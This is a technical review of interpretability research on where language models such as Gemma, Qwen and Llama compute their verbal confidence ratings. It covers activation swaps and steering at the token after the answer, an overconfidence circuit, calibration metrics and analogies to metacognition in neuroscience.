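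The swap is the best test of whether the newline stores an evaluation of the answer or only the answer itself. Suppose the newline in the hare question stored only the answer, "form". Replacing its vector with one from a question about a river would give the later layers an answer that didn't fit the question. The rating should then fall or become erratic, however confident the model had been about the river. Instead, low ratings rose when the donor question's rating was high, and high ratings fell when the donor's was low. Both shifts were larger than those caused by donors whose ratings matched the recipient's.

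The newline can attend to the question as well as the answer, so its vector might hold a summary of the donor's question and answer for later layers to evaluate, rather than a stored confidence rating. The steering result makes this less likely. The steering direction is a difference between averages over unrelated questions, so it contains no particular question and answer to evaluate, yet it still changes the ratings of new answers. The interventions show that the rating depends on something the newline carries, but this could be an input to the rating, such as how familiar the topic is, rather than the finished rating.

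### The route from the answer to the rating

Kumaran and colleagues tested the just-in-time account with the ten-class prompt by blocking attention from the report position to the question and answer at every layer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control that blocked attention to the token after the newline. Direct attention from the report position to the question and answer therefore contributes little to the rating.

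Blocking attention from the report position to the newline had no effect either, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that confidence is cached. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the information being rerouted through the many tokens in between. They tested this explanation by shortening the prompt and by blocking many connections at once.

The short prompt adds little after the answer except an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 9. Gemma's ratings still helped distinguish correct from incorrect answers under this prompt, with an AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.17 on 2,000 questions. On 500 questions, blocking attention from the report position to the newline now changed up to about 21% of ratings. Blocking attention from the report position to the question and answer changed about 10%, the same as the control. When Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention from the newline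 to the answer, about 20% of ratings changed.

Blocking the newline's access to the answer had the largest effect around layers 22 to 28, and blocking the report position's access to the newline had the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. One would expect this order if information travels from the answer to the newline and then to the report position. The layer numbers are approximate because each block covered 12 consecutive layers and the numbers refer to the middle of the block. Blocks centred on layers 28 and 30 share most of their layers.

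With the ten-class prompt, Kumaran and colleagues blocked a source token from all later tokens at once, which also blocks the indirect routes. In two more tests, they blocked the answer from every later token except the newline.

| Connections blocked in the ten-class prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| Report position to question, answer or both | About 10% |
| Report position to the token after the newline (control) | About 10% |
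| Report position to newline | No effect |
| All later tokens to newline | 20% |
| All later tokens to last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the newline can still attend to it | 20% |
| All later tokens to all answer tokens | 70% |
| The same, but the newline can still attend to them | 40% |

Blocking every route out of the newline changed 20% of the ratings, while blocking only the direct route had no such effect, which supports the rerouting explanation. When no later token could attend to the last answer token, 50% of the ratings changed. When only the newline could attend to it, 20% changed, so relaying through the newline alone prevented more than half of the changes.

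The newline is not the only route, since 80% of ratings stayed in the same class when every later token was cut off from it. When the newline was the only token with access to the answer, 40% of ratings still changed. Some of these changes may be due to general disruption from blocking so many connections, but later tokens may also normally take information directly from the answer.

These experiments count against the just-in-time account if it requires the report position to do the whole evaluation. But the tokens of the rating request also come after the newline and can attend to the answer, so they could do part of the evaluation once the request has appeared and pass the result to the report position. Blocking only the report position's attention does not rule this out, and the 40% figure is consistent with it.

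### How far the rating depends on the newline

In their follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its earlier answers and asked whether each was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N". They used *d′* to measure how well its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. A *d′* of zero means no separation, and higher values mean better separation.

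Scrambling the answer tokens reduced *d′* from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss, and restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered all of the loss. Ablating the newline alone had no detectable effect at any layer, but ablating the last answer token at layer 22 reduced *d′* to −0.21.

Ablating both positions together helps explain this. At layer 27, *d′* was 0.82 when only the last answer token was ablated and 0.31 when the newline was ablated as well. The newline therefore contributes when the last answer token is ablated but isn't needed when that token is intact, so the two positions seem to carry overlapping information.

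Yes-or-no verdicts differ from ratings, and ablating the newline did disrupt some ratings in the earlier experiments. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that holds usable information about an answer's quality in at least two places.

In their conclusion, Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval "the dominant rather than the sole computational pathway" in the settings they studied. That description is reasonable if cached retrieval includes storage at the last answer token, but it is too strong for the newline alone, since most ratings survive when no later token can attend to the newline.

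### Other models, tasks and research groups

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the steering, restoration, ablation and swap experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. The newline again affected the ratings, the next token had little effect by comparison, and the report position became important at later layers. The effects were about as large as in Gemma, except that steering was weaker. This may be partly because the steering examples differed less in confidence. Qwen rarely used the ends of the scale, so its high-confidence examples came from "Likely" and its low-confidence ones from "Unlikely", while Gemma's came from "Almost certain" and "No chance".

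Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma with a confidence scale from 0 to 100 and on two other datasets. Gemma answered 40.2% of questions correctly on BigMath, a set of math problems, and 76.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Restoring the newline worked on both. The swap worked less well on MMLU, where the shift was uneven and, in one direction, only a trend short of statistical significance. They attribute this to Gemma's mostly high ratings on that exam. They report a broadly similar pattern in Magistral Small, apart from the null result for ablation.

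*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), from the same laboratory, extends the result to another task and a newer generation of Gemma. It found that activations just after the answer in Gemma 4 31B, when the prompt had not yet mentioned the choice to stand by the answer or withdraw it, predicted which the model would later do. Steering along a direction derived from the stated confidence also shifted the choice.

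No other research group appears to have published a replication of the newline interventions, successful or failed. The nearest independent work, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), relies mainly on probes. Kale trained them on activations from before and after the model answered, using five open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Probes trained on the post-answer activations were better calibrated at most layers, and calibration was typically best around layers 16 to 24. However, those activations come from the last token of the confidence prompt, by which point the request has already appeared, so they cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

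*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for factual recall, a baseline using only the prompt largely matched what probes could extract. A probe that seems to detect an evaluation of the answer might therefore be detecting mostly how hard the question is, so decoding alone would not show that the model evaluates its answer. This is less of a problem for the swap and steering experiments because they show an effect on the rating, but their high- and low-confidence examples can also differ in difficulty.

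In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give an accurate confidence score after reasoning and compared its activations with the original model's. Training mostly sharpened a structure that was already there. They suggest that the self-assessment builds up across the reasoning and becomes visible only where the score appears. This fits the cached account's claim that evaluation starts before the rating, but it does not identify the token after the answer as the place where confidence is stored.

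The swap requires answers with clearly different ratings, so some models would be poor candidates for a replication. Gemma 3 4B, which Cacioli tested, gave nearly everything the top rating. The published interventions also used mostly short answers. If a model writes several paragraphs, its evaluation could be spread over many tokens, with no single position equivalent to the newline. Kumaran and colleagues also did not test paraphrased prompts, or instructions to respond confidently or uncertainly.

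### Evaluation while answering or while rereading

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model computes its confidence automatically while generating the answer, before any text indicates that a rating will follow. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion because of the text before the newline in each of their two prompts.

| Stage | What comes before the answer | What the model could already use |
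|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | Instructions to answer and then rate confidence, followed by the question | An explicit request for a rating |
| Rating the pasted answer | An announcement of a question and "an answer you previously provided before", followed by the question | A hint that the answer is up for review |

All the interventions took place in the second prompt, where the newline comes before the request for a rating. The model could still be evaluating the answer there because the prompt presents it as an earlier answer, and text that does this often goes on to assess the answer.

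The first prompt asked for a confidence rating at the outset, so it doesn't show what happens when a person asks a question, gets an answer and only then asks how sure the model is. The second prompt doesn't show this either.

The follow-up on error detection shows that Gemma can evaluate an answer it didn't produce. Kumaran and colleagues took 1,929 questions and had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each: a plausible one, a related but clearly wrong one, and one from an unrelated field. They presented each to Gemma as "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. Its average confidence fell from 0.31 to 0.12 to 0.06 across the same three groups. A probe trained on the newline activations for Gemma's own answers predicted its verdicts on GPT-4o's related but clearly wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84.

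The signal at the newline therefore reflects, at least in part, an evaluation of whatever answer is in the text. Answering and rereading differ less than they seem to, because in both cases the network at the newline is processing the answer as input, and only the preceding text differs.

In tests of six open-weight models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found up to 26% higher confidence in a model's own answers than in identical answers attributed to a user. Telling Gemma that it had provided the answer could therefore change the evaluation at the newline, the later translation into a rating, or both. Gemma also accepted 59% of its own wrong answers in the error-detection test, against 31% of the plausible wrong answers from GPT-4o. This comparison is less controlled, because the answers differ and a model's own mistakes tend to be ones it finds plausible.

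In a direct test, the researcher would ask a question in an ordinary conversation, without mentioning confidence, review or an earlier answer, and let the model respond. Only then would the researcher ask for a rating, and intervene at the first token after the answer. Because the request comes later, that token's vector is the same as it would be if nobody had asked for a rating. In a chat, the token may be an end-of-turn marker rather than a newline, so the researcher would have to check the neighbouring positions too.

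If steering and swaps at that position changed the rating, the network would have formed the relevant signal while answering normally. If they failed there but worked after an announcement like the one in the second prompt, the announcement would probably have caused the signal to form. Another test could use the same question and answer as text to translate. An effect there would suggest that the network evaluates answers whenever it reads them, while no effect would suggest that it does so only when the context requires it.

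## What happens in the pass that outputs the rating

The network still has to turn whatever it stored just after the answer into a word or a number at the report position. Zhao and colleagues traced this step in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. In both models, they found a small set of components, mostly in later layers, that raise the rating. Their experiments don't show whether those components evaluate the answer or pass on an earlier evaluation.

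The questions came from PopQA (14,267 short factual questions), MMLU and NQOpen (3,610 questions that people had typed into Google). The models rated each answer on a scale from 0 to 99.

### Replacing a wrong answer with the right one

To trace a signal, researchers need two runs in which it differs. Zhao and colleagues took questions that the model had answered wrongly and made a second version of each conversation with the correct answer as the model's reply, a method they call truth injection. Suppose a model had said that a hare's nest is called a "burrow" and rated that answer at 90. In the second version, its reply reads "form", and it rates that answer instead. The rest of the text is the same.

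Because the rating can be any of a hundred numbers, no single token tracks confidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore defined the target-set logit difference (TSLD), which compares the scores of some high ratings with those of some low ones at the report position:

$$\text{TSLD} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_{c_1} - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} z_{c_1}$$

Here *H* is the set {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99}, *L* is {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}, and *z* with the subscript *c*₁ is the logit of the first token of the number *c*. If the high ratings have an average logit of 12 and the low ones an average of 2, the TSLD is 10. The effect of truth injection is the change in this figure:

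$$\Delta\text{TSLD} = \text{TSLD}_{\text{true answer}} - \text{TSLD}_{\text{wrong answer}}$$

The measure leaves out ratings between 31 and 69 and gives 70 the same weight as 99. Even so, on PopQA the correlation between changes in the measure and changes in the stated number was 0.815 in Qwen and 0.734 in Llama.

The correct answer got a higher rating than the wrong one in some pairs, a lower rating in others, and almost the same rating in the rest. Zhao and colleagues traced only the pairs in which truth injection sharply lowered the TSLD, because opposite effects would have cancelled out in the averages. Their circuit therefore comes from cases in which the model rated its own wrong answer higher than the correct one.

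The drop they describe as inflated confidence collapsing when the truth appears would also occur if the model's self-evaluation worked properly but its beliefs were wrong. A model that believes a hare's nest is called a burrow should give the correct answer, "form", a low rating.

In the control experiments, other substitute answers lowered confidence about as much as the true one did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to the answer the model committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. In effect, the pairs compare an answer the model chose with one it did not choose.

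*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models give an answer higher confidence when the chat format presents it as their own. That effect can't explain the difference, because in truth injection both answers appear in the model's own turn. The rating must depend on something about the answer's text, such as how likely the model was to produce it or how well it fits the information the model retrieves about the subject.

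### A small circuit in the later layers

Zhao and colleagues scored every connection in the network by its estimated effect on the TSLD and kept the top 3,000. That is under 0.6% of the connections in Qwen and under 0.5% of the 693,267 in Llama. With only about this many connections intact, the network reproduced at least 70% of the difference between the two versions of the conversation, and with more connections the figure levelled off above 85%. Removing the 3,000 connections and keeping all the others eliminated about three quarters of the TSLD:

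| Model | Dataset | TSLD, full network | TSLD without the circuit | Share eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | PopQA | 10.05 | 2.13 | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | NQOpen | 9.68 | 2.43 | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 4.79 | 1.23 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | NQOpen | 4.55 | 1.18 | 74.1% |

The TSLD stayed positive, so without the circuit both models still leaned towards high ratings, only less strongly.

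In Qwen, almost all the important components are MLPs in the last third of the network, in layers 24 to 35 of 36 (counting from zero). Llama's circuit starts lower, and its most important component is an attention head in layer 14 of 28, followed by the MLP in layer 27 and a head in layer 13. Of the ten highest-scoring components on PopQA, eight in Qwen and seven in Llama are also in the top ten on both other datasets. Zhao and colleagues repeated the search in Qwen 2.5 7B on PopQA and NQOpen. The top components were again nearly all MLPs, in layers 18 to 27 of 28, and nine of the top ten were the same on both datasets.

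These components don't act independently. When Zhao and colleagues ablated Qwen's top ten one at a time on PopQA, the reductions in TSLD added up to about 20.3, twice the size of the whole signal. Ablating all ten together reduced TSLD by 8.5. This could happen if several components sit on the same path, since each ablation would then remove much of the same signal and the sum would count it more than once.

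The late location is less informative than it may seem. The TSLD is calculated from the scores of number tokens, which the network produces only after its last layer. Any process that ends in a number needs components near the last layer that score some number tokens higher than others. These components would probably also be similar across datasets, because the model writes the same numbers whether the question is about history or chemistry.

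A comparison with factual recall is more relevant to the claim of a distinct stage. Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on the same Qwen examples, but traced the score of the answer instead of the rating. The two top-ten lists shared three components, a Jaccard overlap (shared components divided by all components on either list) of 0.18. The recall circuit also extended through earlier layers. Rating an answer and recalling a fact therefore rely on largely different components in this model. Some of that difference is expected, though, because one circuit produces numbers and the other produces names and words.

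Zhao and colleagues also traced the pairs in which truth injection raised confidence, and found no overlap with the original top ten. They take this as evidence that their circuit is specific to overconfidence. However, a circuit that writes ratings in general, with components that can move the number up or down, could also produce this result. A component that raises the TSLD in one group of pairs could lower it in the other, so its score would change sign. If the ranking goes from the most positive score to the most negative, that component could be at the top of one list and the bottom of the other.

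These results support a separate place for the rating, in the sense that a limited set of components carries out much of the computation that produces it. They don't show that the rating has a separate function. Zhao and colleagues describe the circuit as insensitive to correctness and suggest that it may impose a high rating by default.

### Better ratings or only lower ones

Zhao and colleagues then used the circuit to make the models less overconfident in two ways. For mean ablation, they replaced the outputs of the top ten components at the report position with averages from the truth-injected runs. For steering, they subtracted a multiple of the average difference between the two versions (wrong answer minus true answer). They calculated this difference from the selected pairs and applied it to every question in the dataset, including those the model had answered correctly. On PopQA,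 the best steering strength reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. Mean ablation reduced Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018.

A constant rating equal to the model's accuracy also has an ECE of zero, as Model A did earlier. If the accuracy is *p*, the Brier score of that constant rating is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Qwen answered about 17% of the PopQA questions correctly and Llama about 20%. Constant ratings would therefore give Brier scores of 0.141 and 0.160, which are useful baselines for the results:

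| Ratings on PopQA | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no intervention | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| Qwen, steering at α = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| Qwen, steering at α = 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| A rating of 17% for every answer | 0 | 0.141 |
| Llama, no intervention | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Llama, mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Llama, steering at α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| A rating of 20% for every answer | 0 | 0.160 |

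Llama's ECE of 0.018 is the most striking figure in the paper, but the accompanying Brier score is no better than a constant rating would get. Mean ablation could easily have this effect, because it inserts the same values for every question, and those values come from runs that Zhao and colleagues selected for their low confidence.

Steering at moderate strength does slightly better than a constant rating, by 0.011 in Qwen and about 0.014 in Llama, so the steered ratings must still contain some information about which answers are right. The original ratings could have contained that information too, hidden by their high average. Comparing AUROC before and after the intervention would show whether the ranking improved, but Zhao and colleagues report neither value.

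They found that steering worked best at moderate strength in most settings, and suggest that stronger steering disrupts useful parts of the confidence computation. For Qwen on PopQA, a simpler explanation is that all the ratings fall as α grows. The ECE improves until the average rating is near the accuracy of 17%, and after that the ratings are too low. If every rating were zero, the ECE and the Brier score would both equal the accuracy, and at α = 0.8 both are 0.170.

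The results on MMLU were weaker. Qwen's best Brier score there was 0.263, down from 0.310 but still worse than the 0.25 a model would get by rating every answer at 50%, whatever its accuracy. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the ECE without steering was 0.647 on PopQA and 0.626 on NQOpen. Steering brought it down to 0.068 and 0.109, but these figures alone don't show whether the ratings became better or only lower.

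Zhao and colleagues also tried standard calibration methods, which adjust the ratings after the model has given them. One of these, Platt scaling, fits a single S-shaped curve that converts each rating into a new one. In all four comparisons it achieved a lower ECE than steering or mean ablation, for example 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. Because the curve rises, it keeps the ratings in the same order, so even an ECE this low can be reached without the model getting better at assessing itself. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Platt scaling learns from half of the dataset with the correct answers marked, while the steering vector comes from a small set of examples. Steering also had an advantage, since its figures use whichever strength gave the best result on the evaluation questions.

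Zhao and colleagues say that they did not aim to outperform these methods, and they treat the lower ECE as further causal evidence for the circuit. It shows that the circuit can shift the overall level of the ratings. Subtracting the same vector for every question adds no information about any particular answer, but it could reveal existing differences, for instance by spreading out ratings that were nearly all at the ceiling.

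### How a late circuit can use a stored signal

Both the just-in-time account and a stored evaluation would need a late output circuit, so finding one doesn't favour the just-in-time account. Kumaran and colleagues found that a signal at the newline affects the rating. The model outputs the rating at the report position, so attention has to bring the signal there from the newline, and later layers have to convert it into the score of a token such as "8" or "Likely".

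The two accounts assign different jobs to the same components:

| Step in the rating pass | Cached retrieval account | Just-in-time account |
|---|---|---|
| At or just after the answer | The network evaluates the answer and stores the result | The network represents the answer |
| Attention from the report position | Fetches the evaluation | Fetches the question and the answer |
| Later layers at the report position | Convert the evaluation into a rating | Evaluate the answer and convert the result into a rating |

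Truth injection changes the answer, which would change the rating under either account. If the evaluation is already stored, replacing "burrow" with "form" changes the stored value that the late components receive. If the network evaluates the answer at the report position, the late components receive a different answer to evaluate. Ablating the late components lowers the rating in both cases.

Neither the two-turn procedure nor the map of connections can settle the matter. The map has one node for each attention head and MLP, shared across all token positions, so the MLP in layer 30 is the same node whether it is processing the answer or the final token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested individual components only at the report position, so they established that those components matter there, but not where their input comes from.

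The layer numbers are loosely consistent with a stored signal. In Gemma 3 27B, interventions at the newline worked best around 40% of the way up the network, and blocking the report position's attention to the newline had the largest effect a little past halfway. Llama's two important heads are about halfway up, and several of its important MLPs are near the top. This pattern would be expected if the heads fetch an evaluation and the MLPs convert it into a number, but it would look much the same if the heads fetched the answer. Comparing depths across models of different sizes is also imprecise.

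Studying the attention heads could help decide between the accounts, because only attention can move information from one position to another. Kumaran and colleagues have not yet identified the heads that carry the signal from the newline. Researchers could check where Llama's heads in layers 13 and 14 get the information that affects the rating. If it comes from the tokens just after the answer, the heads may be retrieving a stored evaluation. Information from the answer itself would be harder to interpret, since the last answer token may also hold an evaluation.

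A combined experiment could use Qwen 2.5 7B, which both groups have studied. The researcher would run a truth-injection pair, copy the activations just after the answer from the wrong-answer run into the true-answer run, and block all later tokens from attending to the answer itself. The block is needed because copying the activations doesn't prevent that attention. If the rating rose to its level in the wrong-answer run, and the late components behaved as they had there, those components would be using something stored after the answer. A swap with an unrelated question would then help show whether the stored information was an evaluation of the answer or only its content.

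### The direction behind hedged wording

People also express doubt through wording, as in "maybe a form" or "I don't know". *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) defines the uncertainty of an answer as one minus the probability that a listener would give to the claim after hearing it. Ji, Yu and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, estimate this uncertainty for several answers to each question, then averaged the estimates.

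They then looked for a matching direction in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took the activations at the last token of each question and averaged them separately for the questions that led to the most and the least hedging. The difference between the two averages gave the direction. From the middle layers upward, the two groups formed clearly separate clusters. Adding the direction to the activations made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction taken from TriviaQA questions also worked on two other datasets.

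This direction can't represent an evaluation of the written answer, because the model hasn't written an answer yet. It may reflect how familiar the question is, or the model's tendency to decline to answer. Ji and colleagues counted refusals as highly uncertain answers, so hedging and declining are hard to separate in their results.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question many times. In Llama 3.1 8B, its correlation with hedging was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA. How doubtful a model sounds can therefore be almost unrelated to how consistently it answers.

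To correct this, Ji and colleagues steered the hedging towards the level implied by semantic entropy. Across the three datasets, the share of questions that Llama answered wrongly without hedging fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. The average uncertainty expressed in its wrong answers rose from 0.49 to 0.61, while in correct answers it rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. Refusals also increased, from 19.1% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Unlike the uniform steering of Zhao and colleagues, this method added more hedging where the model was more often wrong, because semantic entropy provided information about each question from outside the pass that produced the answer.

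### Neurons that flatten the output

The last layer can also change how concentrated a model's output probabilities are without changing which token is most likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied this in several earlier models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. It examined entropy neurons, which write strongly to the residual stream but in directions that the final matrix maps almost to zero.

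Entropy neurons work through normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size just before the final matrix. When an entropy neuron makes the vector longer, normalization shrinks everything else in it, and all the logits move closer together. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 0.87. If the neuron halves the logits, that probability drops to 0.67, but the first token is still the most likely.

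At the report position, an entropy neuron could bring the probabilities of "85" and "70" closer together and reduce the TSLD, while leaving "85" as the model's rating. Zhao and colleagues subtract the logits of low ratings from those of high ratings partly to remove changes that affect all logits equally. This removes an amount added to every logit, but not the effect of multiplying every logit by the same factor. Such scaling is unlikely to explain most of their results, because the TSLD correlates strongly with the stated number. Still, the TSLD can change when the stated number doesn't.

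The same neurons can act when the model produces its answer. They could lower the probability of "form" from 0.87 to 0.67 while leaving it the model's first choice. The answer's log-probability therefore depends partly on a late adjustment that has little effect on which answer the model gives.

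## Whether the confidence signal is more than the probability of the answer

When a model answers "form", the probability of that answer already measures how strongly the model favoured it. If the confidence rating only reports that probability, it has no separate function, even though it has its own place in the network.

### Two accounts from decision neuroscience

Neuroscientists have asked the same question about animals. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes a 2009 experiment by Kiani and Shadlen in which monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction of motion by looking at one of two targets. On some trials a third target offered a smaller but certain reward, and the monkeys tended to take it when the motion was weak or ambiguous. Neurons in an area of the parietal cortex normally fire faster as evidence builds up for the target they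 represent. When the monkey took the certain reward, they fired at a rate about halfway between their rates for a chosen and an unchosen target. Kiani and Shadlen concluded that one signal could support both the choice and the confidence in it, with no separate monitoring process.

This is a first-order account. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, show what such a system cannot do. Suppose the dots move left (*d* = −1) or right (*d* = 1), each equally often. The system receives a noisy sample *X* with mean *d* and variance σ², and it chooses "right" if *X* is positive. The probability that the choice is correct is then

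$$P(\text{correct} \mid X) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X|/\sigma^2}}$$

Because |*X*| cannot be negative, this probability never falls below 0.5. Any sample that favoured the other option would also have changed the choice, so the system can assign low confidence to its choice but can never rate it as probably wrong.

In a second-order account, confidence uses another sample, whose noise differs at least partly from the first. Suppose σ is 1 for both samples and their noise is independent. The first sample is 0.05, so the system chooses "right", and the second is −1.5. On its own, the second sample gives odds of about 0.05 to 1 that "right" is correct. The choice is also evidence, because a system with this much noise chooses "right" 84% of the time when the dots move right and 16% when they move left. That multiplies the odds by 5.3, which gives a confidence of about 21%, so the system has detected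 a probable error. It becomes less able to detect errors as the two samples become more alike, and if they are identical, the account reduces to the first-order one.

Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate, postdecisional model, which keeps the original signal and adds evidence that arrives after the choice. Yeung and Summerfield cite an experiment in which people moved a handle towards one of two targets and sometimes changed course, more often from the wrong target to the right one. The stimulus disappeared once they began to move, so they must have kept processing what they had already seen. A postdecisional system can also detect errors, so error detection rules out the simplest first-order model but does not show that there is a fully separate evaluation.

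Kumaran and colleagues apply this argument to language models in their study of error detection. They reason that a model that always picks the most probable token gives its highest confidence to the answer it chose, so it has no basis for detecting an error. This conclusion is too strong for open questions. The most probable answer has a probability of at least 50% when there are two options, but it might have only 20% when there are thousands. A system that reported only this probability would then correctly rate its own answer as probably wrong. However, the probability alone would not show which alternative was better, or reveal an error in an answer that had a high probability.

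Partial independence from the answer's probability is not enough to make the confidence signal useful. Fleming and Daw's second-order model also covers confidence that is only a noisy copy of the decision signal. For the rating to contain a real evaluation, the part of it that the answer's probability doesn't explain has to help predict whether the answer is right.

### How much of the rating the probability explains

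Kumaran and colleagues measured how much of the variation in Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings the probabilities of the answer tokens could predict. They used the mean, lowest and highest log-probability, the variance across tokens, and the log-probabilities of the first and last tokens. The lowest log-probability was the best single predictor, with an *R*² of 0.101, and all six measures together did no better, at 0.100. Adding the newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38 percentage points of the variance.

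The mean log-probability explained only 8.4% of the variance in the ratings. The log-probabilities came from the run that produced the answer, while the ratings came from a second run with the answer pasted in. Using separate runs does not explain the weak result, because the mean log-probability explained even less of the variance, 4.9%, in ratings from the same run.

The activations may contain more information than the 38 points indicate. In another analysis, Kumaran and colleagues penalized large weights by an amount chosen to suit a different token, and the newline's activations predicted the ratings with an *R*² of about 0.75.

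Most of the variance in the rating therefore depends on something other than these six summaries. This does not show that the rating is a better judgement, because the analysis predicts the rating, not whether the answer is right. The mean log-probability was slightly better than the rating at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Some of the extra variance could come from the model rating certain topics highly whether or not its answers are right.

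### The token that launches the answer

The colon before the answer allows a more direct test, because the model produces the first answer token from the colon's final-layer vector. If the rating were a readout of the signal that selected the answer, changing that vector should change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues steered the colon, replaced its vector with an average, and restored its original vector after corrupting both the colon and the answer. None of these interventions affected the rating more than interventions at a control token did. A probe predicted the rating from the colon with an *R*² of only about 0.2.

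The restoration test is the weakest of the three. The colon's vector can represent the answer the model would give, but scrambling the answer tokens leaves no meaningful answer to compare it with. The test would therefore show no recovery even if the model based its confidence on that comparison.

The null result from ablation is more informative because the answer was left intact. It shows that the rating does not need the colon's vector at any one layer. But the network could estimate the answer's probability again at the newline, without using information from the colon. The rating would then come from a separate computation that produces about the same probability.

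A second look at the answer could plausibly add information beyond the answer's probability. Kumaran and colleagues compare answering to recall and evaluating to recognition. To answer the question about the hare's nest, the model has to get from "hare" and "nest" to "form". Once "form" is in the text, later positions can also use whatever the network associates with that word, which may or may not include hares. Similarly, a person who cannot recall a name can often reject a wrong one.

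### Predicting the model's verdict on its own answer

The error-detection study tests whether the model uses this extra information. Gemma first answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, it judged whether each answer was correct, yes or no. It then answered again in a third prompt that included its first answer and its verdict. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Lucky sampling could not have caused the gain, because the software always picked the most probable token.

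Kumaran and colleagues then tried to predict two things: the verdict, and whether the second answer was correct. The predictors matter for reading the results:

| What is predicted | Predictors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | Mean answer log-probability | 0.668 |
| | Log-probability and stated confidence | 0.832 |
| | Log-probability and whether the answer was correct | 0.766 |
| | Log-probability, correctness and stated confidence | 0.865 |
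| | Newline activations | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | Mean answer log-probability | 0.481 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.737 |
| | Newline activations | 0.958 |
| Second answer correct, among wrong answers that the model changed | Log-probability, stated confidence and strength of the verdict | 0.475 |
| | Newline activations | 0.614 |

The figures for predictors that don't use activations vary somewhat within the paper. Its appendix gives 0.530 for log-probability and 0.703 for stated confidence among wrong answers, and 0.908 for log-probability, correctness and stated confidence combined. In both sets of figures, log-probability barely predicts which wrong answers the model will reject, while stated confidence predicts this fairly well.

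These AUROCs measure agreement between two of the model's own reports, the rating and the verdict. Correctness was already among the predictors, so the rise from 0.766 to 0.865 cannot come from telling right answers from wrong ones. The rating and the verdict must share something else, which could equally be a bias or an insight.

The verdicts are better evidence of insight. Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. The log-probability of an answer predicted its correctness with an AUROC of 0.76. If log-probabilities for right and wrong answers followed normal distributions of equal width, a cut-off that rejected 2% of the right answers would reject only about 15% of the wrong ones. This comparison is rough because real log-probabilities will not fit that assumption exactly, but the gap suggests that the verdict uses information about correctness that is not in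 the answer's log-probability.

Kumaran and colleagues take the activations' advantage over the rating to mean that the rating is an incomplete report of a richer internal signal. But the comparison favours the activations because they come from the same pass as the verdict, while the rating comes from an earlier prompt and has only ten levels. Two ratings of the same answer agreed only moderately when the prompts differed, so variation between prompts could explain much of the gap.

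The tests with wrong answers written by GPT-4o don't settle the question either. Gemma accepted plausible wrong answers more often than absurd ones, but it would also have given the absurd ones a much lower probability. Kumaran and colleagues did not use the log-probability of the supplied answer as a predictor in those tests, although anyone with the model's weights can compute it.

### Which errors the model can correct

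The last two rows of the table cover 856 wrong answers that Gemma later changed. About a third of the changes produced the right answer. Gemma's stated confidence, the log-probability of its first answer and the strength of its verdict could not predict which changes would do so, separately or together. The activations at the newline were only modestly predictive.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its answer. But the second answers were often long and contained reasoning, so a correction could have come from that reasoning. A predictor built only from the words and lengths of the question and answer also reached 0.585 for the correctness of second answers, not far below 0.614, although the two figures may cover different sets of questions.

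The probe did better in other settings. In Qwen 2.5 7B it reached an AUROC of 0.679, against 0.575 for the behavioural measures. When Gemma had to correct GPT-4o's wrong answers, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.813 to 0.859. Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly by itself, so the probe may have been detecting which questions Gemma could answer. In a task with three possible labels, the AUROC was 0.862. The activations in that task also contain the model's wrong label, which may have helped the probe because some wrong labels may be easier to correct than others.

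### Shared components behind accuracy and uncertainty

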